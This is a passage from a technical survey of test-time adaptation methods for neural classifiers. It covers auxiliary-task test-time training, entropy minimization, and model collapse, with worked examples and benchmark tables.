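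Restoration, like any other processing of the received image, cannot reduce the Bayes error. It helps only by putting the remaining information into a form the frozen classifier can use.

Invented detail can also make a classifier overconfident. Suppose a blurred digit on a number plate is an 8 with probability 60% and a 3 with probability 40%. The best guess is always 8, which is right 60% of the time. A diffusion model that samples originals in the correct proportions will produce a sharp 8 in 60% of cases and a sharp 3 in the rest, so the classifier will be right with probability

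$$0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%.$$

The classifier will also assign nearly all the probability to one label each time, because the restored digit is sharp. Averaging its predictions over many restorations would recover the 60–40 split.

FoCal's viewpoint correction has the same weakness. If a photograph of a mug shows no handle, TRELLIS has to generate the far side without evidence of whether it has one. The new view may be easier to classify, but a handle in it is not evidence that the real mug has one.

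### Changing the camera settings

A system that controls its camera can sometimes avoid the loss by taking another picture. Suppose a sensor records brightness up to 255, and two parts of a scene have brightness 300 and 400. The sensor records both as 255, so no later processing can distinguish them. At half the exposure, it records them as 150 and 200. The candidates $\mathcal{T}$ can be settings of exposure, focus and camera position, with the energy computed on a new picture taken at each setting.

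Singhal and colleagues tried this in eight virtual scenes, adjusting three numbers for camera position and three for rotation to minimize FoCal's energy. The camera tended to settle on upright views of prominent objects, with some failures. The experiment was exploratory and did not measure classification accuracy or vary exposure and focus. A search over 500 views took about four minutes.

A real camera would also need time to move and take each picture, and the scene might change in the meantime. Low energy only means that the picture is typical, so a robot inspecting a cracked pipe could lower the energy by pointing its camera at a nearby toolbox. The search therefore has to keep the pipe in view.

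## Training on an auxiliary task at test time

Test-time training continues to train the network on the inputs it receives in deployment, instead of repairing those inputs. The system has no labels for the main task, so it uses an auxiliary task whose correct answers it can generate itself. For example, it can rotate an image and train the network to predict the angle. This helps only if the changes to the network's features that improve performance on the auxiliary task also improve it on the main task.

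### Predicting rotations before classifying

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, introduced the method for image classifiers. Their network has the shape of a Y. A shared feature extractor with weights $\theta_e$ feeds two branches, or heads. The main head classifies the object, and the other head predicts whether the image is turned by 0°, 90°, 180° or 270°. The method has five steps:

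1. Before deployment, train the whole network on labelled source images, minimizing the sum of the classification loss $L_m$ and the rotation loss $L_s$.
2. When a test image $x$ arrives, make randomly cropped, mirrored and turned copies of it.
3. Take ten gradient steps on the rotation loss for these copies, $\theta_e\leftarrow\theta_e-\eta\,\nabla L_s(x)$.
4. Classify the image with the updated extractor and the unchanged main head.
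5. Restore the original weights before the next image.

An online version takes one gradient step per test image and keeps the updated weights. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, its error averaged 20.4%, compared with 22.6% for a domain-adaptation method that trained on the source data and the whole unlabelled test set together. Sun and colleagues suggest that the online version did better because it could forget the source distribution, whereas the other method needed features that worked for both the source and test distributions.

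Some of the benefit comes from learning two tasks before deployment. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of ordinary test images, the error was 17.4% for a plain classifier, 16.7% after joint training on both tasks and 15.9% after test-time training.

### When an auxiliary step lowers the main loss

Let $g_m$ and $g_s$ be the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses at the current weights $\theta$. A gradient step on the auxiliary loss with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta g_s$, so to first order it changes the main loss by $-\eta\,g_m\cdot g_s$. The main loss falls if the two gradients point in similar directions.

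Sun and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that the main loss is convex and $\beta$-smooth (its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the change in the weights) and that neither gradient is longer than $G$. If $g_m\cdot g_s>\epsilon$ for some positive $\epsilon$, then one step of size $\eta=\epsilon/(\beta G^2)$ lowers the main loss. Smoothness limits the error of the first-order estimate:

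$$L_m(\theta-\eta g_s)\;\le\;L_m(\theta)-\eta\,g_m\cdot g_s+\frac{\beta\eta^2}{2}\|g_s\|^2\;<\;L_m(\theta)-\frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta G^2}.$$

This calculation doesn't use convexity, so it also applies to a smooth non-convex network. But it covers only one small step, after which the angle between the gradients may change.

The condition also depends on the missing label. Suppose an auxiliary step raises a network's numerical prediction by 0.2, whatever the true label is. The squared error falls from 1 to 0.64 if the prediction was too low by 1, but rises from 1 to 1.44 if it was too high by 1.

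Sun and colleagues tested the idea on a real network by using the labels of all 75 versions of CIFAR-10-C to compute both gradients. Across these test sets, the average of $g_m\cdot g_s$ had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement from test-time training, and 0.89 with the improvement from the online version. Severity may explain part of the correlation, since heavier corruption probably produces larger gradients and leaves more errors to correct.

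In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) call the theorem's explanation shallow because it replaces one unknown (the test distribution) with another (an auxiliary task whose gradients happen to agree with the main task's).

### Reconstructing hidden patches

Gandelsman and colleagues replaced rotation prediction with a masked autoencoder, a network that reconstructs the hidden parts of an image. They divided each image into patches, hid 75% of them, and minimized the squared error of the reconstructed pixels. For each test image, they took 20 gradient steps, using 128 randomly masked copies per step, then classified the unmasked image and reset the weights.

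They started from an encoder trained only for reconstruction, froze it, and trained a separate classifier on its features. Training the encoder for classification as well gave higher accuracy before adaptation, but it worked poorly with test-time training because the updates made the encoder specialize in reconstruction again and lose features the classifier needed.

On ImageNet-C at full severity, the accuracies were:

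| Corruption | Fixed network | After test-time training |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic distortion | 31.6% | 50.7% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 18.4% | 36.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 17.4% | 30.5% |
| Fog | 38.6% | 44.7% |
| Contrast | 6.4% | 9.8% |
| Average of all fifteen | 32.1% | 43.3% |

Training on the auxiliary task improved accuracy much less on images with fog or altered contrast than on those with elastic distortion, the reverse of the pattern with re-estimated normalization statistics. It also raised accuracy from 31.3% to 38.9% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, origami and other renditions of ImageNet classes.

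Gandelsman and colleagues also analyse a linear version in which the corruption is an unknown rotation or reflection $R$, so the system receives $\tilde x=Rx$. A linear autoencoder that keeps one number per input keeps the direction of greatest variance. The fixed model takes that direction from the source covariance $\Sigma$, and the adapted model takes it from

$$M(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\Sigma+\alpha\,\tilde x\tilde x^{\top}.$$

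A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the single test input, which is relevant but noisy. Their theorem states that some $\alpha>0$ gives a lower average error than the fixed model. This can't hold for every $R$, since the fixed model is already exact when $R$ changes nothing. The method also cannot detect a flip, because $\tilde x$ and $-\tilde x$ give the same matrix $M(\alpha)$.

### Overfitting to the auxiliary task

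In *TTT++*, Liu, Kothari and colleagues (2021) show how test-time training can fail even when the main and auxiliary tasks are closely related. Their toy data form two interlocking crescents. The main task is to identify which crescent a point belongs to, and the auxiliary task is to identify which side of a line drawn between the crescents it falls on. After a small network had learned both tasks almost perfectly, the researchers shifted and rotated all the points.

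Test-time training worked well after a small shift. After a large one, the extractor could do well on the auxiliary task by moving the points to a new region of feature space where the main head misclassified them. Liu and colleagues prevented this by also matching the mean and covariance of the test features to values stored from training. In one case of large shift, their method raised accuracy from 50% to 93%, while ordinary test-time training moved the decision boundary further from its correct position.

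They also calculate the accuracy of a network whose updated features contain no more information about the class $y_m$ than the auxiliary label $y_s$ does. If the features are otherwise perfectly aligned, it is

$$\sum_{y_s}P(y_s)\sum_{y_m}P(y_m\mid y_s)^2.$$

With two equally common classes and an auxiliary label that agrees with the class 90% of the time, this gives $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$. With 70% agreement, it gives 58%.

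In rotation prediction, the system picks the angle at random, so it contains no information about the class. With ten equally common classes, the formula gives 10%, the same as guessing. Rotation prediction can still help in practice because recognizing a dog makes it easier to tell which way up it is, but the auxiliary loss does not require the features to distinguish dogs from cats.

For images, Liu and colleagues replaced rotation prediction with contrastive learning, which makes the features of two altered copies of one image similar and those of different images dissimilar. VisDA-C, in the last column of these error rates, tests whether a classifier trained on synthetic images works on real ones:

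| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1% | 12.1% | 58.7% |
| Test-batch statistics | 15.7% | 14.1% | 48.1% |
| Rotation prediction | 14.3% | 11.0% | – |
| Feature matching only | 11.9% | 12.1% | 39.6% |
| Contrastive learning only | 10.7% | 9.7% | 25.7% |
| Both (TTT++) | 9.8% | 9.5% | 22.5% |

Contrastive learning accounts for most of the gain, and feature matching adds to it. The matching needs a large sample of test features, so the method can no longer adapt to a single image. It also assumes that the class proportions have not changed.

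### What the auxiliary task cannot detect

Rotation prediction relies on photographs having a usual orientation. Suppose every test photograph arrives turned 90° clockwise. The system labels each image as "0°" when it arrives, but an accurate rotation head will predict "90°". The gradient steps then train the network to predict "0°" for sideways images. The extractor could do this by giving a sideways dog the features of an upright one, which would also help the classifier, or by changing only the features that indicate orientation. The rotation loss does not favour either solution.

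If each image arrives at its own random angle, the labels in a long stream have no relation to the true orientation, so the rotation head can do no better than give each answer a probability of 25%. It would be more useful to leave the network unchanged and use the rotation head to canonicalize each image.

The auxiliary task can also be too easy or too hard. When Sun and colleagues tested video frames from seven classes, test-time training raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% but left airplanes at 70.2%. Most of the airplane frames had black margins on two sides, so the network could detect the rotation without recognizing the object. An airplane in the sky can also look plausible at any angle, which makes its rotation hard to predict.

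Gandelsman and colleagues tested five classes that look much the same at every angle, including jellyfish and spaghetti squash. On 1,000 corrupted images from these classes, training on rotation prediction reduced the number of correct answers by 18, while training on masked reconstruction increased it by 83. The two methods started from different networks, so only the direction of the changes is comparable.

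Reconstruction can also fail because the features that explain the most pixel variance may have nothing to do with the class. Suppose an autoencoder can keep only one of two independent features. The object feature determines the class and has variance 4, and the background feature has variance 1. The best reconstruction keeps the object. If the background's variance rises to 9 in deployment, keeping the object leaves an error of 9, whereas keeping the background leaves an error of 4. Adaptation therefore reduces the reconstruction error by discarding the object feature, which the classifier needs.

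### Learning how to update

Yeo, Kar and colleagues observed a similar mismatch in *Rapid Network Adaptation* (2023). They took a network that estimates the distance to each point in a photograph and adapted it to blurred photographs with three losses. Training it to match a few measured distances reduced the error in its estimates, but reducing the uncertainty of its predictions or training it to predict the edges in the image did not.

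Their own method replaces gradient descent with a controller, a small second network that learns before deployment how to correct the main one:

1. The main network makes a prediction, and the system obtains a separate error signal, such as rough distances for a few points, calculated by comparing several photographs of the scene.
2. The controller receives the prediction and the signal, and outputs a scale $\gamma_i$ and an offset $\beta_i$ for several layers of the main network.
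3. Each of these layers replaces its activations $z_i$ with $\gamma_i\odot z_i+\beta_i$, where $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel, and the main network predicts again.

The controller trains on labelled source data, never on shifted data, to make the second prediction as accurate as possible. It can therefore learn how much weight to give the signal, which a fixed gradient rule cannot do.

These are the errors for distance estimation (multiplied by 100) on three datasets of indoor scenes:

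| Method | Replica, corrupted | ScanNet | Taskonomy, corrupted | Relative time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 6.08 | 3.30 | 5.74 | 1 |
| Measured points only, no photograph | 4.19 | 2.35 | 1.72 | – |
| Controller | 4.26 | 1.77 | 1.68 | 1.6 |
| Gradient descent, changes kept | 3.16 | 1.76 | 1.48 | 14.9 |

The controller took about 0.01 seconds per adaptation, while gradient descent took 3 to 5 seconds to reach a similar error. But on corrupted photographs, the controller did about as well as a network that filled in the gaps between the measured points without using the photograph. Much of the recovery on these photographs came from the extra measurements, which for Taskonomy were true distances at 0.05% of the pixels.

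The results on ImageNet-C also depended on the signal. When Yeo and colleagues used a signal that identified which of 45 broad groups the correct class belonged to, the controller reduced the error from 61.7% to 41.2%. When the signal was the classes of the 20 most similar training images, which requires no test labels, the error was 54.9%. Tent, which used no extra signal, had an error of 46.2%.

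### Choosing and aligning auxiliary tasks

More recent methods aim to make the two tasks agree or to avoid designing an auxiliary task. In their 2026 survey, Niu and colleagues still describe agreement between the tasks as the condition for success. Among the methods they cover, *CTA* (2025) aligns an encoder trained without labels with one trained on labels, so that their gradients are compatible. SR-TTT passes the main head's output to the reconstruction branch, which ties the reconstruction to the prediction.

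In *T3R*, Truong, Lazovik and Degeler (2026) compared twelve auxiliary tasks for a network that predicts the next state of a water-pipe system. They trained on one pipe system, tested on another, and measured the cosine similarity between each auxiliary task's gradient and the prediction task's gradient during training. Reconstructing hidden measurements at the junctions had a similarity of 0.12, while every other task was below 0.02. One update on this task reduced the prediction error by 31%. Reconstructing hidden data about the pipes had a similarity of 0.008 but raised the error by 5%, so a small positive similarity in training does not guarantee a benefit.

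T3R also learns rotation matrices that align the gradients of the two heads. At test time it uses them to convert the auxiliary gradient into a substitute for the missing main gradient, so it can update most of the main head as well as the extractor. On pipe systems left out of training, an ordinary network had a root-mean-square error of 0.360. T3R's error was 0.247 before any update, 0.237 after one update and 0.297 after forty. Most of the advantage therefore came from how T3R trained the network before test time, and forty updates undid part of that advantage.

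Durasov, Shocher and colleagues (2024), in *IT3*, use the consistency of the network's own answers, so the same method works for images, tables and aircraft shapes. The network $f_\theta$ receives an input $x$ and a candidate answer. In training it learns to return the correct answer whether the candidate is the correct answer or a blank, written $0$. At test time, the system feeds the network's first answer back in and minimizes the change:

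$$\big\|F\big(x,f_\theta(x,0)\big)-f_\theta(x,0)\big\|.$$

$F$ is a frozen copy of the original network. If the adapting network also produced the second answer, an update could move that answer closer to a wrong first one. Freezing $F$ reduces this risk, but if $F$ returns a wrong answer unchanged, the loss is zero, so minimizing it does not correct the answer.

Test-time training is also used on data other than images. *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2025) uses the Y-shaped design for patients at different hospitals. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) generates new training examples from the test data instead of using a separate auxiliary task.

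### Fast weights as memory

Researchers also use the name "test-time training" for a way of remembering long texts. Some layers of the model contain fast weights, which change with every token, and the changes last for the rest of the text. Niu and colleagues distinguish this method from adaptation to distribution shift because it can be useful even when the test data have the same distribution as the training data.

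In a simple version, each token supplies a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, and the layer takes a gradient step towards producing the value from the key:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,(W_{t-1}k_t-v_t)\,k_t^{\top}.$$

If the key has length 1 and $\eta=1$, then $W_tk_t=v_t$ exactly, so a later token with the same key can retrieve the value. During earlier training, the model learns which keys and values are worth storing.

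Language models can also take gradient steps on solved examples in a prompt. *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025) analyses one such step and finds that the gain depends on how well the pretrained weights align with the new task.

A better memory does not by itself undo a transformation. As with the ciphered prompts, a model can use fast weights to predict the substitute words without connecting them to the original ones.

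## Minimizing the uncertainty of the network's predictions

Test-time training needs a network that learned a second task before deployment. Entropy minimization works with any trained classifier, because it uses the main task's own predictions. For predicted probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{k}p_k\log p_k,$$

which is zero when the network is certain and $\log K$ when it considers all $K$ classes equally likely. The method adjusts the network to lower the entropy on test inputs.

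Like many papers, *WISE-ATTA* (2026) motivates minimizing uncertainty by describing many shifts as mainly lowering the network's confidence without changing the predicted class. A shift that did only this would not reduce accuracy, so there would be nothing to repair. The method can help because all inputs share the same weights, so an update driven by some inputs also changes the predictions for others.

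### How Tent works

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) introduced entropy minimization as a complete method for test-time adaptation. For each batch, Tent re-estimates the normalization statistics, makes its predictions, and takes one gradient step to reduce their average entropy. The step changes only the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of each normalized channel, which make up under 1% of the network's parameters. These changes take effect from the next batch. When Wang and colleagues let the step change every parameter, the network never did better than it did without adaptation.

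On ImageNet-C, averaged over all severities, Tent had an error of 44.0%, the best result at the time. Re-estimating the statistics alone gave 49.9%, and a network trained on adversarial noise had an error of 50.2%. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, Tent lowered the error from 40.8% to 14.3%.

Tent did not improve accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2, the two newly collected sets of ordinary photographs. Its results on digits depended on which dataset the network was trained on. A network trained on photographed house numbers misclassified 18.2% of MNIST digits, and one pass of Tent reduced the error to 10.0%. A network trained on MNIST misclassified 71.3% of the house numbers, and Tent raised the error to 79.8%.

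### What an entropy step does

With two classes, A and B, the network outputs a single number $z$, the logit, and the probability of B is $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Since $dH/dp=-z$ and $dp/dz=p(1-p)$,

$$\frac{dH}{dz}=-z\,p(1-p).$$

A gradient step therefore adds a multiple of $z\,p(1-p)$ to the logit. This has the same sign as $z$, so each prediction moves further to the side it is already on. With a step size of 1:

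| Probability of B | Logit | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | +0.10 | 0.623 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | +0.20 | 0.916 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | +0.05 | 0.990 |

The push is strongest at a probability of about 0.82. It weakens towards 0.5, where the prediction favors neither class, and towards 1, where there is little entropy left to remove. The push does not depend on the true label. If an image with $p=0.9$ belongs to class A, a step on the ordinary training loss would lower its logit by 0.9, but the entropy step raises it by 0.2.

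An input's own gradient can never correct its prediction, so any correction has to come through shared parameters. Suppose the only adjustable parameter is a bias added to every logit, and that in training class A had a logit of −3 and class B a logit of +3. A shift then adds a constant to all the logits. The bias moves by the average of $z\,p(1-p)$ over the batch:

| Constant added | Logits of A and B | Share of A | Change in bias |
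|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 and +4 | 50% | −0.070 |
| 3.5 | +0.5 and +6.5 | 50% | +0.064 |
| 1 | −2 and +4 | 10% | +0.043 |

In the first row, class A is closer to the boundary and pushes the bias harder, so the bias moves down until the logits are back at −3 and +3, which undoes the shift exactly. In the second row, both classes are on B's side of the boundary and push the bias the same way, so the network eventually classifies everything as B. The third row has the same shift as the first, but class B is so common that its many small pushes outweigh the larger pushes from class A.

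Entropy minimization therefore relies on the classes still forming separate clusters, with most of each cluster on its own side of the boundary. It cannot correct consistent, confident errors. If a transformation swapped the two classes, so that A had +3 and B had −3, the entropy would be the same as before and adaptation would leave the bias unchanged.

### Pseudo-labels and class diversity

An older method, pseudo-labelling, treats the network's top prediction as the correct label and trains on it. For two classes, the gradient on the logit has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is now the probability of the predicted class. This is 0.40 at $p=0.6$ but only 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so the least reliable predictions have the most influence. Many versions therefore ignore predictions below a confidence threshold. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, pseudo-labelling with such a threshold had an error of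 15.7% on CIFAR-10-C, slightly worse than Tent.

Both losses are lowest when the network gives every input the same class with complete certainty. Liang, Hu and Feng (2020), in *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?*, rule this out in their method, SHOT, with a term for class diversity. If $\hat p_k$ is the average probability of class $k$ over the target data, they minimize

$$\mathbb{E}[H]+\sum_k \hat p_k\log\hat p_k.$$

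A network that assigns every input to the same class now scores 0, while one that assigns each input to a class with probability 1 and predicts all $K$ classes equally often scores $-\log K$.

SHOT freezes the final classification layer and trains the layers before it, passing over the target data up to 15 times. It also improves the pseudo-labels. Suppose an image of the second class gets the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Ordinary pseudo-labelling would train the network to predict the first class for it. SHOT instead computes an average feature vector for each class, weighted by the predicted probabilities, and gives the image the label of the nearest average. The image can then get the right label if it resembles other images of the second class.

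Liang and colleagues tested these parts separately, with the following accuracies:

| Training loss | OfficeHome | VisDA-C |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.2% | 46.6% |
| Ordinary pseudo-labels | 64.1% | 76.6% |
| Entropy | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Entropy and diversity | 70.5% | 80.4% |
| Entropy, diversity and nearest-average labels | 71.8% | 82.9% |

On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, minimizing entropy alone made the network worse, but minimizing entropy with a diversity term improved it by 10 points. The diversity term assumes roughly balanced classes. If 90% of the inputs belong to one class, it rewards the network for mislabelling many of them.

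### Agreement across altered copies

A single image has no class balance to preserve, and a network can lower its entropy on that image simply by raising the probability of the class it already predicts. MEMO, by Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), encourages predictions that are both confident and consistent across altered copies of the image. It averages the network's predictions for these copies and takes one gradient step to reduce the entropy of the average. It then classifies the original image and resets the network.

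Suppose the network gives one copy a 99% probability of being a cat and another copy a 1% probability. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.06, but their average is 50%, which has the maximum entropy of 0.69. MEMO can lower the entropy of the average only by making the predictions agree.

MEMO reduced ResNet-50's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 69.9%. Most of that reduction came from mixing in the image's own normalization statistics, which alone lowered the error to 71.4%. A vision transformer improved more, from 49.4% to 40.6%. Minimizing the entropy of the prediction for each copy separately gave 41.2%, so on this benchmark, making the predictions agree helped little beyond making each one confident. With 64 copies, MEMO took about a second per image. When Zhang and colleagues let the updates carry over from one image to the next, MEMO tended to end up predicting the same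 class for every image.

TIPI drops the demand for certainty. Nguyen, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, in *TIPI*, look for a barely visible change to the image that alters the prediction as much as possible, then train the network to give the changed image $x'$ the same prediction as the original $x$:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x')\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

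KL measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and $\epsilon$ limits the change to any pixel to 2/255 of its range. The prediction for $x$ stays fixed during the step because otherwise the network could make the predictions match by giving every image the same answer.

The main benefit is with small batches. These are accuracies on CIFAR-10-C:

| Images in the batch | Test-batch statistics | Tent | TIPI |
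|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% | 17.4% | 78.6% |
| 10 | 75.1% | 74.0% | 80.3% |
| 200 | 79.6% | 81.4% | 81.5% |

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that the target error is at most a term that grows with the disagreement, plus the error on the changed images. This bound would guarantee good performance if the changes included whatever turns target images back into source images. Tiny pixel changes cannot undo a rotation or a shuffle, so the bound guarantees little for those shifts. Because the original prediction serves as the training target, adaptation also does not correct confident wrong predictions.

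### Tuning a prompt

In vision-language models such as CLIP, the prompt can also be adapted. These models classify an image by comparing it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt tuning replaces the vectors for the shared words, "a photo of a", with adjustable ones and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Niu and colleagues list prompts, normalization layers and small added weight matrices among the parts that test-time methods update.

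A typical version makes altered copies of the test image, keeps those with the most certain predictions, and adjusts the prompt to lower the entropy of their average prediction, which is MEMO's loss. It resets the prompt before the next image so that mistakes do not build up.

A new prompt changes the captions' features but not the image's. If fog has shifted all the image features in roughly the same direction, a new prompt may be able to shift the captions' features to match. But no prompt can separate cats from dogs if the fog has given their images the same features.

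### Choosing which inputs to learn from

Other methods keep Tent's loss but adapt on only some of the inputs. EATA, from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), skips inputs with high entropy, on the grounds that their gradients are unreliable, and inputs whose predictions resemble those from inputs already used for adaptation. It also penalizes changes to weights that mattered for the source data. In tests of a successor from *Uncertainty-Calibrated Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2024), skipping inputs also cut the number of gradient computations from 50,000 to 32,364 with almost no effect on accuracy.

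The entropy threshold is hard to set. A threshold that is too low leaves too few inputs to learn from, and one that is too high lets harmful inputs through. Uncertain inputs can also be the useful ones. In the first row of the bias example, class A has an entropy of 0.37 and class B 0.09. A threshold of 0.2 would discard all of class A, and the remaining inputs would move the bias in the wrong direction.

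SAR, from *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023), adds protection against the bad inputs that pass the filter:

1. Skip the input if its entropy is above a threshold.
2. Compute the entropy gradient $g$ and move the weights a short distance $\rho$ uphill, to $\theta+\rho\,g/\|g\|$.
3. Compute the gradient again there, and apply it to the original weights $\theta$.
4. If the running average of the entropy falls suspiciously low, restore the weights from before deployment.

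Steps 2 and 3 favour flat regions, where the entropy stays low even if a later noisy update moves the weights. Step 4 is needed because a network can become very certain by predicting one class for everything. *Adapt in the Wild*, an extension of the same work, found that gradients often explode at the start of this failure and then shrink to almost nothing. The two-class formula predicts this shrinking, which leaves almost no gradient to move the network out of the failure.

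*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) proves that adapting to an input can make the network worse even when the prediction has extremely low entropy. Its method, DeYO, adds a second test to the entropy check. It destroys the shapes in the image and measures how much the prediction changes. If the network still predicts "cow" afterwards, for example, it was probably relying on the grass, so DeYO skips the image.

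Even DeYO's results can depend heavily on the random seed. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* ran it with several seeds on images with zoom blur, one image at a time. Two runs ended with nearly equal entropies, 0.247 and 0.241, but their accuracies were 45.1% and 34.6%.

### Why it helps at first and hurts later

Entropy minimization can improve accuracy even without initially correct predictions to reinforce. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, tested this on ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise at severity 3. They removed every image that the network initially classified correctly, about 45% of the total, ran Tent on the rest, and measured accuracy on separate images. Accuracy rose by 10.50 points, compared with 12.38 when they removed nothing. It still rose by 7.88 points when they removed every image whose correct class was among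 the network's top ten predictions.

So Tent can learn from a set of inputs even if some of its predictions are wrong. The bias example is too simple to explain this, since inputs that were all on the wrong side would push the bias the wrong way. With 1,000 classes, though, a misclassified image may still share most of its features with its true class, and tightening the clusters may correct for noise shared by all the images.

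Press and colleagues then tracked a ResNet-50's features over 50,000 Tent updates on many kinds of corruption. Accuracy first rose and then fell, but the feature clusters became tighter in both phases in more than 98% of cases. The clusters stayed close to the average features of the classes in clean images while accuracy rose, then drifted away as it fell. Larger drifts went with larger losses of accuracy (a correlation of −0.79). Tightening the clusters lowers entropy wherever they are, but the frozen final layer only works if they stay roughly in their original places.

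This drift is hard to monitor because measuring it requires source data. Press and colleagues instead count the predictions that change during adaptation, giving more weight to confident ones. Many changes suggest that the features were poorly clustered before adaptation. Across 23 datasets, using this weighted count to estimate the unadapted network's accuracy gave an average error of 5.75 percentage points.

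### How collapse begins

Collapse is the extreme failure, in which the network comes to predict one or a few classes for every input. Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, trace it to a bias that exists before adaptation starts. They ran entropy minimization on images of breast tissue from different hospitals and on ImageNet-C, and recorded how often the network predicted a particular class:

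| Shift and class | True share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to 4, "normal" | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 to 5, "normal" | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Fog, "geyser" | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

Adaptation nearly removed the mild bias but made the severe biases total, much as in the first two rows of the bias example. The network presumably confuses fog with steam, so it classifies many foggy images as geysers before adaptation.

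Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, analyse collapse in a simpler system. Inputs are single numbers from two Gaussian clusters with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, and the classifier stores an estimate of each mean. It gives each new input a pseudo-label, then moves the estimate for that class a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the inputs it has just labelled. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1, $p_0$ the true share of class 0, and $d_t$ the expected distance from the estimate for class 0 to $\mu_1$. They prove that

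$$d_t-d_{t-1}\le\alpha\,p_0\Big(|\mu_0-\mu_1|-\frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t}\Big).$$

The estimate for class 0 therefore moves towards the other class whenever

$$\epsilon_t>1-\frac{d_{t-1}}{|\mu_0-\mu_1|}.$$

Suppose the two class means are 0 and 4. If 10% of the inputs labelled 0 belong to the other class, all the inputs with that label average 0.4, so the estimate drifts from 0 to 0.4 and stops. An error rate of 25% would move it to 1. A constant error rate therefore shifts the estimate by a limited amount, and collapse requires the rate to keep rising. If the classes are equally common, collapse ends at an error rate of 50%, when every input is labelled 0 and the estimate is 2, the mean of all the data. A smaller $\alpha$ slows the drift but does not change the condition for collapse.

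In a real classifier, the error rate can rise by itself, because moving the estimate also moves the boundary, so the classifier mislabels more examples from the other class. Hoang and colleagues do not derive this feedback. They set the error rate by deliberately flipping labels, so the theorem describes how rising errors affect the classifier but not when errors will start to rise.

### Balancing the predicted classes

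If over-predicted classes lead to collapse, giving them less influence may help prevent it. Nielen and colleagues' method, DSBR, divides each input's entropy by $K\hat P(\hat y)$, where $\hat P(\hat y)$ is a running estimate of how often the network predicts the class it assigned to that input. In the third row of the bias example, this gives the 10% of inputs on A's side the same total weight as the 90% on B's side. The bias then moves by −0.070, as it does with balanced classes. DSBR would not help in the second row, where no predictions of class A remain to reweight.

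Nielen and colleagues compared current methods on ImageNet-C at the highest severity. They used a ResNet-50 with group normalization, which computes statistics separately for each image and makes Tent more stable when batches are small. ROID, another recent method, repeatedly averages the adapted weights with the original ones.

| Method | ResNet-50, batches of 64 | ResNet-50, single images | ViT-B/16, batches of 64 |
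|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.4% | 31.4% | 39.8% |
| Tent | 32.2% | 30.8% | 51.9% |
| SAR | 36.7% | 35.8% | 54.2% |
| DeYO | 44.1% | 43.9% | 61.8% |
| ROID | 46.8% | 0.1% | 64.6% |
| DSBR | 49.7% | 41.6% | 64.9% |

On the breast-tissue images, a ResNet-50 averaged 87.4% accuracy without adaptation, 87.9% with Tent and 96.5% with DSBR. Tent's accuracy varied widely, falling to about 50%, the level of guessing, on a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs. On brain scans with three types of tumour, a smaller network started at 42.9%, and none of the methods gained more than 1.5 points. Nielen and colleagues attribute this to the weak starting network, which had few scans to train on.

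## Adapting to a stream that keeps changing

A network that learns from its own predictions needs most of them to be right, and after a large shift they may not be. If the shift happens in small steps, the network may still classify most inputs correctly at each step and relearn the classes as their inputs change.

### Following a gradual shift

Suppose two equally common classes lie on opposite sides of a circle, A at 0° and B at 180°, and the data then rotate by 180°. The system cannot tell from inputs collected afterwards that the classes have swapped places. But if it also receives data at every 10° of the rotation, each cluster stays close to its previous position, so the system can carry its label through the whole turn. The steps must be small, because a jump of 170° puts the clusters where a turn of 10° in the other direction would have put them, and the system would swap the labels.

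Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied an algorithm that uses such a path. Gradual self-training starts with a classifier $h_0$ trained on labelled source data. At each step $t$, the current classifier labels a new set of inputs $S_t$, and a new classifier trains on those pseudo-labels. In the notation of *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022),

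$$h_t=\arg\min_{f}\sum_{x\in S_t}\ell\big(f(x),\,h_{t-1}(x)\big).$$

In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues also dropped the 10% of inputs with the least confident predictions at each step.

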